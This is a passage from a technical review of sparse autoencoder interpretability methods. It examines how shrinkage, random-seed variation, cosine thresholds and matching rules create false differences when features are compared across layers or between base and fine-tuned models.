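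Scaling every token's vector to the same norm is worse for the constant feature, because the error then varies within a layer. Suppose two tokens at layer B have norms of 20 and 60, and each contains the feature at size 2. After scaling to norm 10, the feature has size 1 on the first token and 0.33 on the second, so the latent fires on the first but not on the second.

In *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu (2024) found L0s of around 100 at some layers and around 10 at others, and so recommended normalising the inputs when training SAEs on several layers. Hu also expected shrinkage to be more evident for inputs with high norms. With a fixed penalty and no scaling, the one-latent formula implies the opposite, because the same shortfall is a smaller fraction of a larger activation. Reconstructions at the last layer of Pythia-70m are nearly full length, which seems to fit the formula better.

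Norm growth also increases squared error directly. If the norm of the residual stream quadruples and the SAE's relative error stays the same, the squared error rises sixteenfold. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers at once, so they divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Otherwise, the layers with the largest norms would have dominated the loss.

### Which matching scores shrinkage affects

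Pure shrinkage doesn't change a latent's direction. In the two-layer example, the decoder cosine is 1 as long as both latents exist. The retrained decoders in Pythia-70m support this fairly well, since their average cosine with the originals was 0.983, a turn of about 11 degrees. Wright and Sharkey found that weak, frequent latents turned more than others, so the penalty may distort some directions too. Still, an average turn of this size would pass a typical matching threshold.

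Squared distance is much less reliable if it includes the size of the latents. The vectors $1.6d$ and $0.4d$ have a squared distance of 1.44, although they represent the same feature at the same strength. A different latent at B with size 1.6 and a cosine of 0.75 has a squared distance of only 1.28, so the matching would choose it over the correct one. (SAE Match also minimises squared error, but folds each latent's firing threshold into its weights to account for differences in scale.)

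The co-activation score ignores constant factors, so it is still 1 when a feature that always has size 2 appears four times weaker. But real features vary in strength, and shrinkage removes their weakest activations. Suppose a feature has size 1, 2 or 3 equally often at both layers. Shrinkage subtracts 0.4 from each size at layer A and 1.6 at layer B, both in original units.

| True size | Estimate at A | Estimate at B |
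|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The co-activation score falls only to about 0.94, but the overlap (Jaccard similarity) falls to 0.67. The feature fires at B only on tokens where it also fires at A, but a third of its firings at A have no match at B, so necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.67. A researcher would probably conclude that the feature had specialised. Absorption produces the same pattern, but here the missing tokens are the ones where the feature is weakest.

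### Remedies and what they leave in place

Wright and Sharkey corrected shrinkage after training. They froze the encoder, gave each latent a scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder without the L1 penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's output increases perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token. The correction removed 24% of this increase, while training only the scaling factors and the constant term removed 16%.

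Because the encoder was frozen, the same latents fired on the same tokens as before, so the method can't recover a feature that shrinkage had already set to zero. Multiplication also can't fully undo a subtraction. In the table above, the best single factor for layer B turns 0, 0.4 and 1.4 into about 0, 0.9 and 3.3, when the true sizes are 1, 2 and 3. Retraining the encoder might have helped, but when Wright and Sharkey tried it, far more latents fired per token.

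Later designs removed the cause of the shrinkage during training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) described the Gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. One part of its encoder determines which latents fire, another estimates how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs usually don't penalize the size of activations, so the latents that fire can keep their full strength. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that TopK was easier to tune and gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

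These designs can still lose a feature when the stream grows. Suppose the penalty is a fixed $\lambda$ for each active latent, as is usual with JumpReLU. For a feature of size $x$, a latent that fires at the correct strength adds $\lambda$ to the loss and one that stays off adds $x^2$, so the latent should fire only when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With a cutoff of 0.6 and both layers scaled to norm 10, the two-layer feature has the correct size at A and is missing at B. TopK is unaffected if everything at a layer grows by the same factor, because the ranking stays the same. But a feature that stays at size 2 while other features grow can drop out of the top $k$.

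BatchTopK has another problem with norms, because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of activations. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that a high norm inflates all of a token's latent values, so the token gets more of these activations regardless of how well the directions fit. If layer B has a few tokens with very high norms and layer A doesn't, the same $k$ will distribute activations differently over the text.

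Some shrinkage can also remain without an L1 penalty. Noise in a regression's input lowers the coefficient it learns, and Wright and Sharkey expect interference between features to have this effect on SAE encoders, especially for rare features. Shi and colleagues describe something similar in toy models of superposition, where a non-linear decoder suppresses interference but in doing so shrinks the values it reads.

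The newer designs do not also remove splitting or absorption, because they all still reward sparsity, which Chanin and colleagues identified as the cause of absorption. Hedging remains too, since Chanin and colleagues traced it to the reconstruction loss.

### The best measured case

The clearest measurements of false differences come from a comparison of two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. They used a crosscoder, a type of SAE that researchers also apply to several layers of one model. It reads the activations of both models and computes one shared activation $f_j$ for each latent, but gives the latent a separate decoder vector for each model. The L1 version has the penalty

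$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if its base decoder is close to zero and its chat decoder is not. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that chat training created the feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways a feature that both models share could get this label.

One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature always has size 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, in the same direction. As in the two-layer example, squared error lets the loss separate into one term per model, and the formula for a single latent applies to each. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.5, the chat decoder keeps a contribution of 1.5 and the base decoder goes to zero. Norms differ between the models too, since Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model.

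The other is *latent decoupling*, where a shared feature is represented by a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together, instead of by one latent with two decoders. Both arrangements give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, because the penalty sums the decoder norms. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. With BatchTopK, the pair uses two active latents where one would be enough.

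To test for these problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model. They took the latent's chat direction and activations and found the factor that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2 .$$

They computed $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way and took the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

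Fitting each latent to two different targets separates the two causes. To test for complete shrinkage, they fitted the latent to the part of the activations that the crosscoder's other latents leave unexplained, which should still contain a feature that has no base decoder. To test for decoupling, they fitted it to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations, which contains the feature if other latents have supplied it. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second.

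Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 version produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK version produced 134. Some of the L1 latents had ratios that reached about 0.5 in the first test, which indicates shrinkage, and many had ratios as high as those of shared latents in the second, which indicates decoupling. In 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents, the cosine similarity was above 0.9. The latents in about 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs probably reflect a real difference in how the models use the same direction.

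Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, counting an apparently new latent as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | New latents, L1 | False, L1 | New latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
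| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The 98.3% figure comes from a small set, 58 of 59 latents, in a comparison between a reasoning model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning. BatchTopK found no new latents in that comparison, so its zero false positives are little evidence of its accuracy. The Gemma chat result is stronger evidence because it involves thousands of latents.

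An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports the Gemma result. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the top-ranked latents with the largest norm differences closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured, and adding the other half closed 6%. With L1, ranking by norm difference didn't pick out the important latents, but ranking by the two ratios did, almost as well as with BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder had learned some real differences that couldn't be identified from the decoder norms.

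In the L1 crosscoder, the shrinkage ratio also correlated with how often a latent fired (rank correlation 0.83), but BatchTopK showed no such relation. Together with the Pythia-70m result, this suggests that the one-latent formula leaves out something important about frequent features.

### How far the result carries over to layers

Complete shrinkage should carry over directly to comparisons between layers, because the calculation only requires the same feature to be weaker, relative to the penalty, in one set of activations than in the other. Separate SAEs usually have decoder directions of length one, so shrinkage shows up as a latent that fires weakly, rarely or never, instead of a decoder with zero norm.

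Latent decoupling doesn't occur across separately trained SAEs. It requires a dictionary that could use either one shared latent or two specific ones, and separate dictionaries share no latents. It could still occur in an L1 crosscoder trained on several layers.

Using the test between layers requires care with scaling and average activations. In the two-layer example, fitting A's latent to the original activations at both layers gives a ratio of 1, which correctly shows that the feature is unchanged. Fitting it to the scaled activations gives 0.25, which could be mistaken for a feature that had mostly disappeared. Layers also differ in their average activation. If every vector at B has a constant component of size 1 along the feature's direction, the ratio is 0.5 even when the feature is absent, so the researcher should subtract the average first.

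The ratio is harder to interpret when a feature really changes direction. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their directions in the base and chat models, but a feature may turn substantially between distant layers. If it turns by 45 degrees and keeps its size, the ratio is 0.71. If it turns by 90 degrees, the ratio is 0, the same as if the model had removed it. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a feature is gone, though a high ratio is good evidence that an apparently lost feature is still present.

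Of these results, the false-positive rates are the least likely to apply to comparisons between layers. They were highest for the medical and reasoning models, where fine-tuning probably changed little and so left few real differences to find. Neighbouring layers are also similar, so a large share of the apparent losses between them could be false when the SAEs use an L1 penalty. But Minder and colleagues studied only middle layers of fairly small models. Their percentages also combine the effects of shrinkage and decoupling, and decoupling doesn't occur in separate SAEs.

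## How much mismatch appears when only the random seed differs?

Two SAEs with identical settings, trained on the same activations, learn partly different latents if their weights start from different random values. The training loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one an SAE reaches. Some mismatch would therefore remain even if a researcher managed to keep width, L0 and the sparsity penalty equal.

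A match rate between layers therefore needs a baseline, which researchers get by training two SAEs on the *same* layer with different random seeds and matching them by the same rule. Any angle between matched latents then comes from the dictionaries, as it does with SAEs of different widths on one layer. If only 75% of latents have a match in this baseline, a rate of 60% between two layers doesn't mean that the model changed or dropped 40% of its features.

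This baseline only detects errors that vary from run to run. If both SAEs absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short", the comparison shows no mismatch there, even though both contain the error.

### How many latents two seeds share

An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that L1 SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small learned similar directions from different seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not.

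Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Their SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M shared 42%. A blog post by EleutherAI, where both authors work, reports about 53% for two TopK SAEs.

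Adding more seeds reduced the mismatch only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't show that a latent would reappear with another seed. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in another SAE fired on short strings inside longer words.

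These percentages can't be used directly as a baseline for the residual stream. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between residual-stream SAEs than between feed-forward ones, though not in Pythia. Overlap also fell when SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training.

The matching rule matters at least as much. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs from three seeds at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The SAEs shared under 2% of their latents by the strict rule and just under 10% when a decoder cosine above 0.7 was enough. A small penalty on the squared SAE weights raised these figures to about 35% and 50% of the surviving latents. However, most latents died, with only 1,699 of 16,384 surviving at $k=40$. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the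 gain came from the smaller effective dictionary.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) made another change, forcing the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. This reduced the number of dead latents and, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. A seed baseline is therefore valid only if its SAEs were trained by the same method as the SAEs being compared.

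It is unclear whether L1 or TopK SAEs are more stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs agreed more. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs reached an average matched cosine of 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best agreement for each design, and their L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

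### The probability that a latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They picked one SAE as a reference and trained $N$ others from different starting weights. The reappearance probability of latent $i$ is the share of the others that contain a close enough decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}.$$

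They call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%.

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, $k=64$ and a billion training tokens. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Stable latents made up 52.2% of the dictionary, unstable ones made up 9.8%, and the other 38% fell in between. The matching rule lets several latents share a partner, but one-to-one assignment gave nearly the same matches.

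The same measurement was also made on other designs at this layer and width, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
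| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAEs were the most stable, in line with Paulo and Belrose, but they reconstructed the activations less well at a similar L0. High stability also doesn't imply correct latents, because two seeds can learn the same mixture of features. Among the TopK SAEs, lower $k$ gave more stability, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix several features.

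Longer training reduces the mismatch between seeds, but with diminishing returns. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Reappearance across seeds therefore separated the trained model from the random one, but many of the random model's unstable latents still received high interpretability scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) likewise recommends random baselines because high scores alone don't show that an SAE has found features the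 model learned.

In the trained model, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Removing a random set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A match rate that counts every latent equally therefore gives a lot of weight to latents that contribute little.

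More frequent latents were also more stable in the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, where the average matched cosine rose from 0.514 for the rarest latents to 0.964 for the most frequent. But frequency is not a reliable substitute for a seed test, because Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of unmatched latents that fired more often than widely shared ones.

### What the cosine threshold does to match rates

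A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

Real activations aren't spread evenly in all directions, which can raise the cosines. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero. Cluster centres are not trained latents, but the same threshold would be easier to pass at layers where decoder directions contain more of the mean.

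Raising the threshold must lower the match rate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold reduced the stable share and increased the unstable share for every design they tested. The order of the designs stayed the same, so the threshold affects comparisons between designs less than it affects the percentages.

For comparisons between layers, the threshold also interacts with seed noise. Suppose each dictionary's latent has a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, with errors perpendicular to each other and to the feature at both layers. If the feature turns by an angle $\varphi$ between the layers, the measured cosine is

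$$c^2\cos\varphi.$$

With $c=0.9$, two seeds at the same layer give a cosine of 0.81, which passes a threshold of 0.7. Between layers, the latent stops matching if its true direction turns by just over 30 degrees, whereas a latent recovered without error could turn 45 degrees. At a threshold of 0.8, the limits are about 9 degrees for the noisy latent and 37 degrees for the exact one. The same threshold therefore allows less real drift in latents that SAEs recover less accurately.

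### Why early layers can look unsettled

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the seed baseline varies across layers. It can therefore distort the profile of match rates across layers, whereas a constant baseline would lower every rate equally and leave the profile intact. These are their results for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
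| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

In GPT-2, stability increased with depth on both measures. In Gemma 2, the unstable share fell steadily with depth, but the stable share dipped at layer 12. Pythia was less regular. Small differences in this table probably mean little, because the stable share at layer 7 of GPT-2 is 44.7% here but was 52.2% in the main experiment, which used the same width. The sevenfold drop in GPT-2's unstable share is less likely to be due to this kind of variation.

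Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2 and found each latent's nearest neighbour at the next layer. Stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

This could create a false difference between layers. Suppose the model carries every feature from each layer to the next without changing its direction. If a dictionary recovers a given feature 60% of the time at an early layer and 90% of the time at a late one, about 60% of latents will match between early layers and about 90% between late ones. A researcher would conclude that the model changes its features more in the early layers, even though only the reliability of the SAEs differs. Published comparisons tend to show more mismatches in early layers.

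The profile could also partly reflect real changes between layers. Unstable latents often represent word fragments, and a model may well combine these fragments into words and phrases in its early layers. Latents with no match at the next layer could then be both hard to recover and present in only a few layers. The next-layer matches alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Dictionary width also affects how the unstable share varies across layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the GPT-2 dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 and rose slightly at layer 10, from 3.1% to 4.0%, so most of the gap between the layers disappeared. In Pythia at layer 7, the same increase raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%.

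Synthetic data suggests why the effect can go in either direction. With 80 true features and 160 latents, Song and colleagues' dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 with each other, because each SAE had several good ways to use its spare latents. With 800 features and 80 latents, the averages were 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 with each other. Agreement falls when a dictionary is too wide or too narrow, and the best width may differ between layers, so a baseline measured at one layer or width can't be used for another.

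### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent that fails to reappear may still describe something that every SAE represents. Suppose one dictionary has three latents along perpendicular axes and another has latents along

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

The latents in the second dictionary are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space as those in the first. But none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the first, so none counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

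Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. The unstable latents of one SAE had an effective rank of 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for an equally large set of stable latents. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as those SAEs' own main dimensions did. This suggests that the individual unstable directions varied from seed to seed but lay in largely the same subspace.

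A synthetic model with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this can arise. Eighty of the features point in generic directions, the other 20 lie in a single plane, and each input is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly from every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs still recovered the subspace shared by those 20 features better than chance.

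Song and colleagues describe a condition that explains the difference. Under idealised assumptions, an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly with $k$ active latents per input must learn a unique dictionary (up to the order and scale of the latents) if no two combinations of $k$ directions produce the same vector. Twenty directions in a plane violate this condition, because any vector in the plane is a weighted sum of many different pairs of them.

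But the plane alone doesn't account for the 25%. Twenty latents spread around it would be only 18 degrees apart on average, so nearly all of them would match at a threshold of 0.7. The SAEs probably had fewer latents in the plane, or latents that mixed in directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

If an unstable latent has no match in a later layer's dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model dropped anything, because that dictionary may span the same region with different latents.

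Researchers can reduce seed dependence by combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the directions that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. The training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

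### SAEs that start from the same weights

A baseline from different seeds is misleading if the SAEs at the two layers started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, used the same initial seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches that SAE Match found between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed.

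Brzozowski and Chung measured how much a shared starting point can affect the similarity of SAEs trained on the same layer. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs from different random starts had an average matched cosine of 0.80. This rose to about 0.89 when the decoders started from the same cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung used this result to challenge archetypal SAEs, which keep each decoder direction close to a mixture of representative data points. The reported stability of archetypal SAEs came from runs whose decoders began with identical directions.

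The size of this effect doesn't carry over directly to Gemma Scope, because cluster centres are not random weights and the two layers in a comparison have different activations. But a shared initialisation could make latents at neighbouring layers agree more than independently trained ones would, hiding some real drift.

### Correcting a match rate between layers

With a suitable baseline, a researcher can make a rough correction. Let $\pi$ be the share of earlier features that persist and $r$ the chance that the later dictionary recovers a persisting feature well enough to match. If recovery is independent of persistence and there are no false matches, the expected match rate is $m=\pi r$, so

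$$\pi = \frac{m}{r}.$$

Suppose 60% of latents match across the two layers, and 75% match across seeds at the later layer. The estimated persistence is then $0.60/0.75$, or 80%. This example is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the studies.

The assumption of independence fails when some features are much more stable than others. In an extreme case, three quarters of the features always reappear and one quarter never do. The average is still 75%, but all the matches come from the stable group. A match rate of 60% then means that 80% of the stable features persisted, but it doesn't show how many of the others did. The true total could be anywhere from 60%, if none of the unstable features persisted, to 85%, if all of them did.

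The estimate also depends on which latents the baseline covers. The 75% is an average over all latents in the later dictionary, including those for features that first appear there, but the correction needs the rate for features already present at the earlier layer. If those features were easier to recover, with a rate of 90%, the estimate would fall from 80% to 67%. A shared initialization can raise the estimate, even above 100%, if it increases the match rate between layers but not the baseline.

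Applying the correction separately to groups of latents with similar reappearance probabilities would reduce these errors. It would work best for the most stable group, where the divisor is close to one. For latents that almost never reappear, the divisor is close to zero, so a few chance matches could change the estimate greatly.

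## What do published layer-to-layer comparisons show?

Most researchers who compare SAEs across layers use ones that someone else trained and released, so they can hold a setting equal across layers only if the released SAEs already share it. The four studies in the table use overlapping collections of SAEs but different matching rules, so their results sometimes differ for the same SAEs. The most recent is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). None of the four measured a seed baseline.

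| Study | Dictionaries | Matching rule | Equal at every layer | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | One-to-one, smallest distance between weights | Width, design | L0, from 59 to 141 |
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Width, design, L1 coefficient, training length | L0, from 12 to 71 |
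| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | Nearest earlier decoder direction | Width, design | L0, probably as in the first row |
| Cho and colleagues | Six models, including the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 collections above | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | Width and design within each collection | L0 |

The GPT-2 settings come from the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, which lists one L1 coefficient (0.00008) and 300 million training tokens for all 12 SAEs. Laptev and colleagues took their descriptions of latents from the same website as Balagansky and colleagues, so the two teams probably used the same SAEs.

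### SAE Match and the gap before layer 10

SAE Match starts from the idea that the latents at layer B are mostly those of layer A in a different order. It looks for the order that brings the weights closest together. If $P(j)$ is the partner of latent $j$, the decoder part of the problem is

$$\min_P \sum_j \left\|d^A_j - d^B_{P(j)}\right\|^2 .$$

Balagansky and colleagues add the same kind of term for the encoder weights and the constants. In a test on layers 19 and 20, using only the decoder weights worked about as well as using the full set of weights, while using only the encoder weights worked poorly.

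Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues "fold" each latent's threshold into its weights. For a JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta$, this means dividing the encoder weights by $\theta$, multiplying the decoder direction by $\theta$ and setting the threshold to 1. A latent with $\theta=2$ that used to fire at 6 along $d$ now fires at 3 along $2d$, so the output is the same. Thresholds grow with depth, as does the residual stream, and they expected matching on folded weights to account for this difference in scale.

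It does so in a slightly different way than one might think. For two folded latents with decoder directions of length one, the squared distance is

$$\theta_j^2+\theta_k^2-2\,\theta_j\theta_k\cos(d_j,d_k).$$

A one-to-one assignment uses every latent exactly once, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for any pairing. The best pairing therefore has the largest sum of $\theta_j\theta_k\cos(d_j,d_k)$. Doubling every threshold at layer B does not change which pairing is best. Overall growth of the stream therefore does not affect a decoder-only match, and folding in the thresholds changes the match only because they differ within a layer.

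Suppose each of two layers has one latent with threshold 4 and one with threshold 1. The cosine is 0.5 between latents with equal thresholds and 0.7 between latents with unequal ones. Without folding, the assignment matches latents with unequal thresholds, because their cosine is higher. Folding multiplies each cosine by both thresholds, so the equal-threshold pairs score $16\times0.5+1\times0.5=8.5$ in total and the unequal pairs score $2\times4\times0.7=5.6$. The assignment then matches latents with equal thresholds, which is an improvement only if features keep their relative strength from layer to layer.

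The evidence that folding helps is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues report a smaller distance between folded weights, but folded matching minimises exactly that distance. Their comparison of meanings, described below, is better evidence, and it also favoured folding. But on layers 14 and 15, Laptev and colleagues found that folding hardly changed how well the matching predicted the next layer, except when the encoder's constants were included in the match. They did find folding useful for rescaling activations after matching. Taking the nearest decoder direction predicted the next layer better than any of the one-to-one assignments.

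Balagansky and colleagues checked whether matched latents mean the same thing by comparing their machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs. GPT-4o mini rated each pair of descriptions as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings across 16 layers, or roughly 100 per layer. The share rated "same" was near zero in the early layers and began to rise after layer 10.

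They also followed latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer. Similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers. Gemma 2 2B has only five layers after layer 20, so similarity from that starting point can't be measured over a longer distance. They matched distant layers both directly and by chaining the matches between neighbouring layers. Chained matches worked for nearby layers and then deteriorated, while direct matches deteriorated less. Both methods use the same dictionaries, so the difference comes from matching errors that accumulate along the chain. If each link is right 90% of the time, a chain of five is right only 59% of the time.

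### Does uneven L0 explain the gap?

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches between early layers mainly to differences in L0. Their dictionaries had an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, compared with 68 to 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When they switched to Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0s were more similar across layers, the matched latents explained significantly more of the variance in the next layer's activations.

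This shows that uneven L0 hurts prediction across layers, but not that it hides true partners. To predict layer 3 from layer 2, the method takes about 141 active latents and adds up their partners' directions, using a decoder trained with 59. The prediction could improve just because the number of directions is closer to the number used in training. A new comparison of descriptions for the more even set would have been more informative, but Balagansky and colleagues report none.

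In their list of SAEs, L0 was nearly even at layers 5 to 9, between 68 and 73, but the share of "same" ratings there was still near zero. So uneven L0 can't be the main reason for the low share at those layers, though an even L0 may still be the wrong value.

A separate test on layers 20 and 21 used SAEs at five levels of sparsity. With one-to-one matching, explained variance peaked at an L0 of about 70, but methods that kept each layer's own decoder showed no such peak. This makes sense because each extra active latent is another one that has to be matched correctly. The peak therefore indicates the sparsity at which one-to-one matching works best on these two layers, not how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that 200–250 features are active at layer 12 of the same model.

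In the layer 3 dictionary, "short" absorbs "starts with S". The neighbouring dictionaries have more than twice its L0, so they may well absorb less. But absorption is an unlikely cause of the near-zero ratings, because a latent that fires on most S words but misses "short" would still have roughly the same description as one that fires on all of them.

In a third comparison, Balagansky and colleagues took the latents active at one layer and predicted the next layer's activations from them in two ways, once with the directions of their matched partners and once with the latents' own directions. In the lower layers, the latents' own directions gave better predictions. Any change the model makes between the layers affects both predictions, so if a latent's own direction describes the next layer better than its partner's does, the partner is probably a poor match. Balagansky and colleagues attribute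 this to errors in the matching, although the same result would occur if the later dictionary contained no good partner. Much of the mismatch in the lower layers therefore seems to come from the dictionaries and the matching rather than the model.

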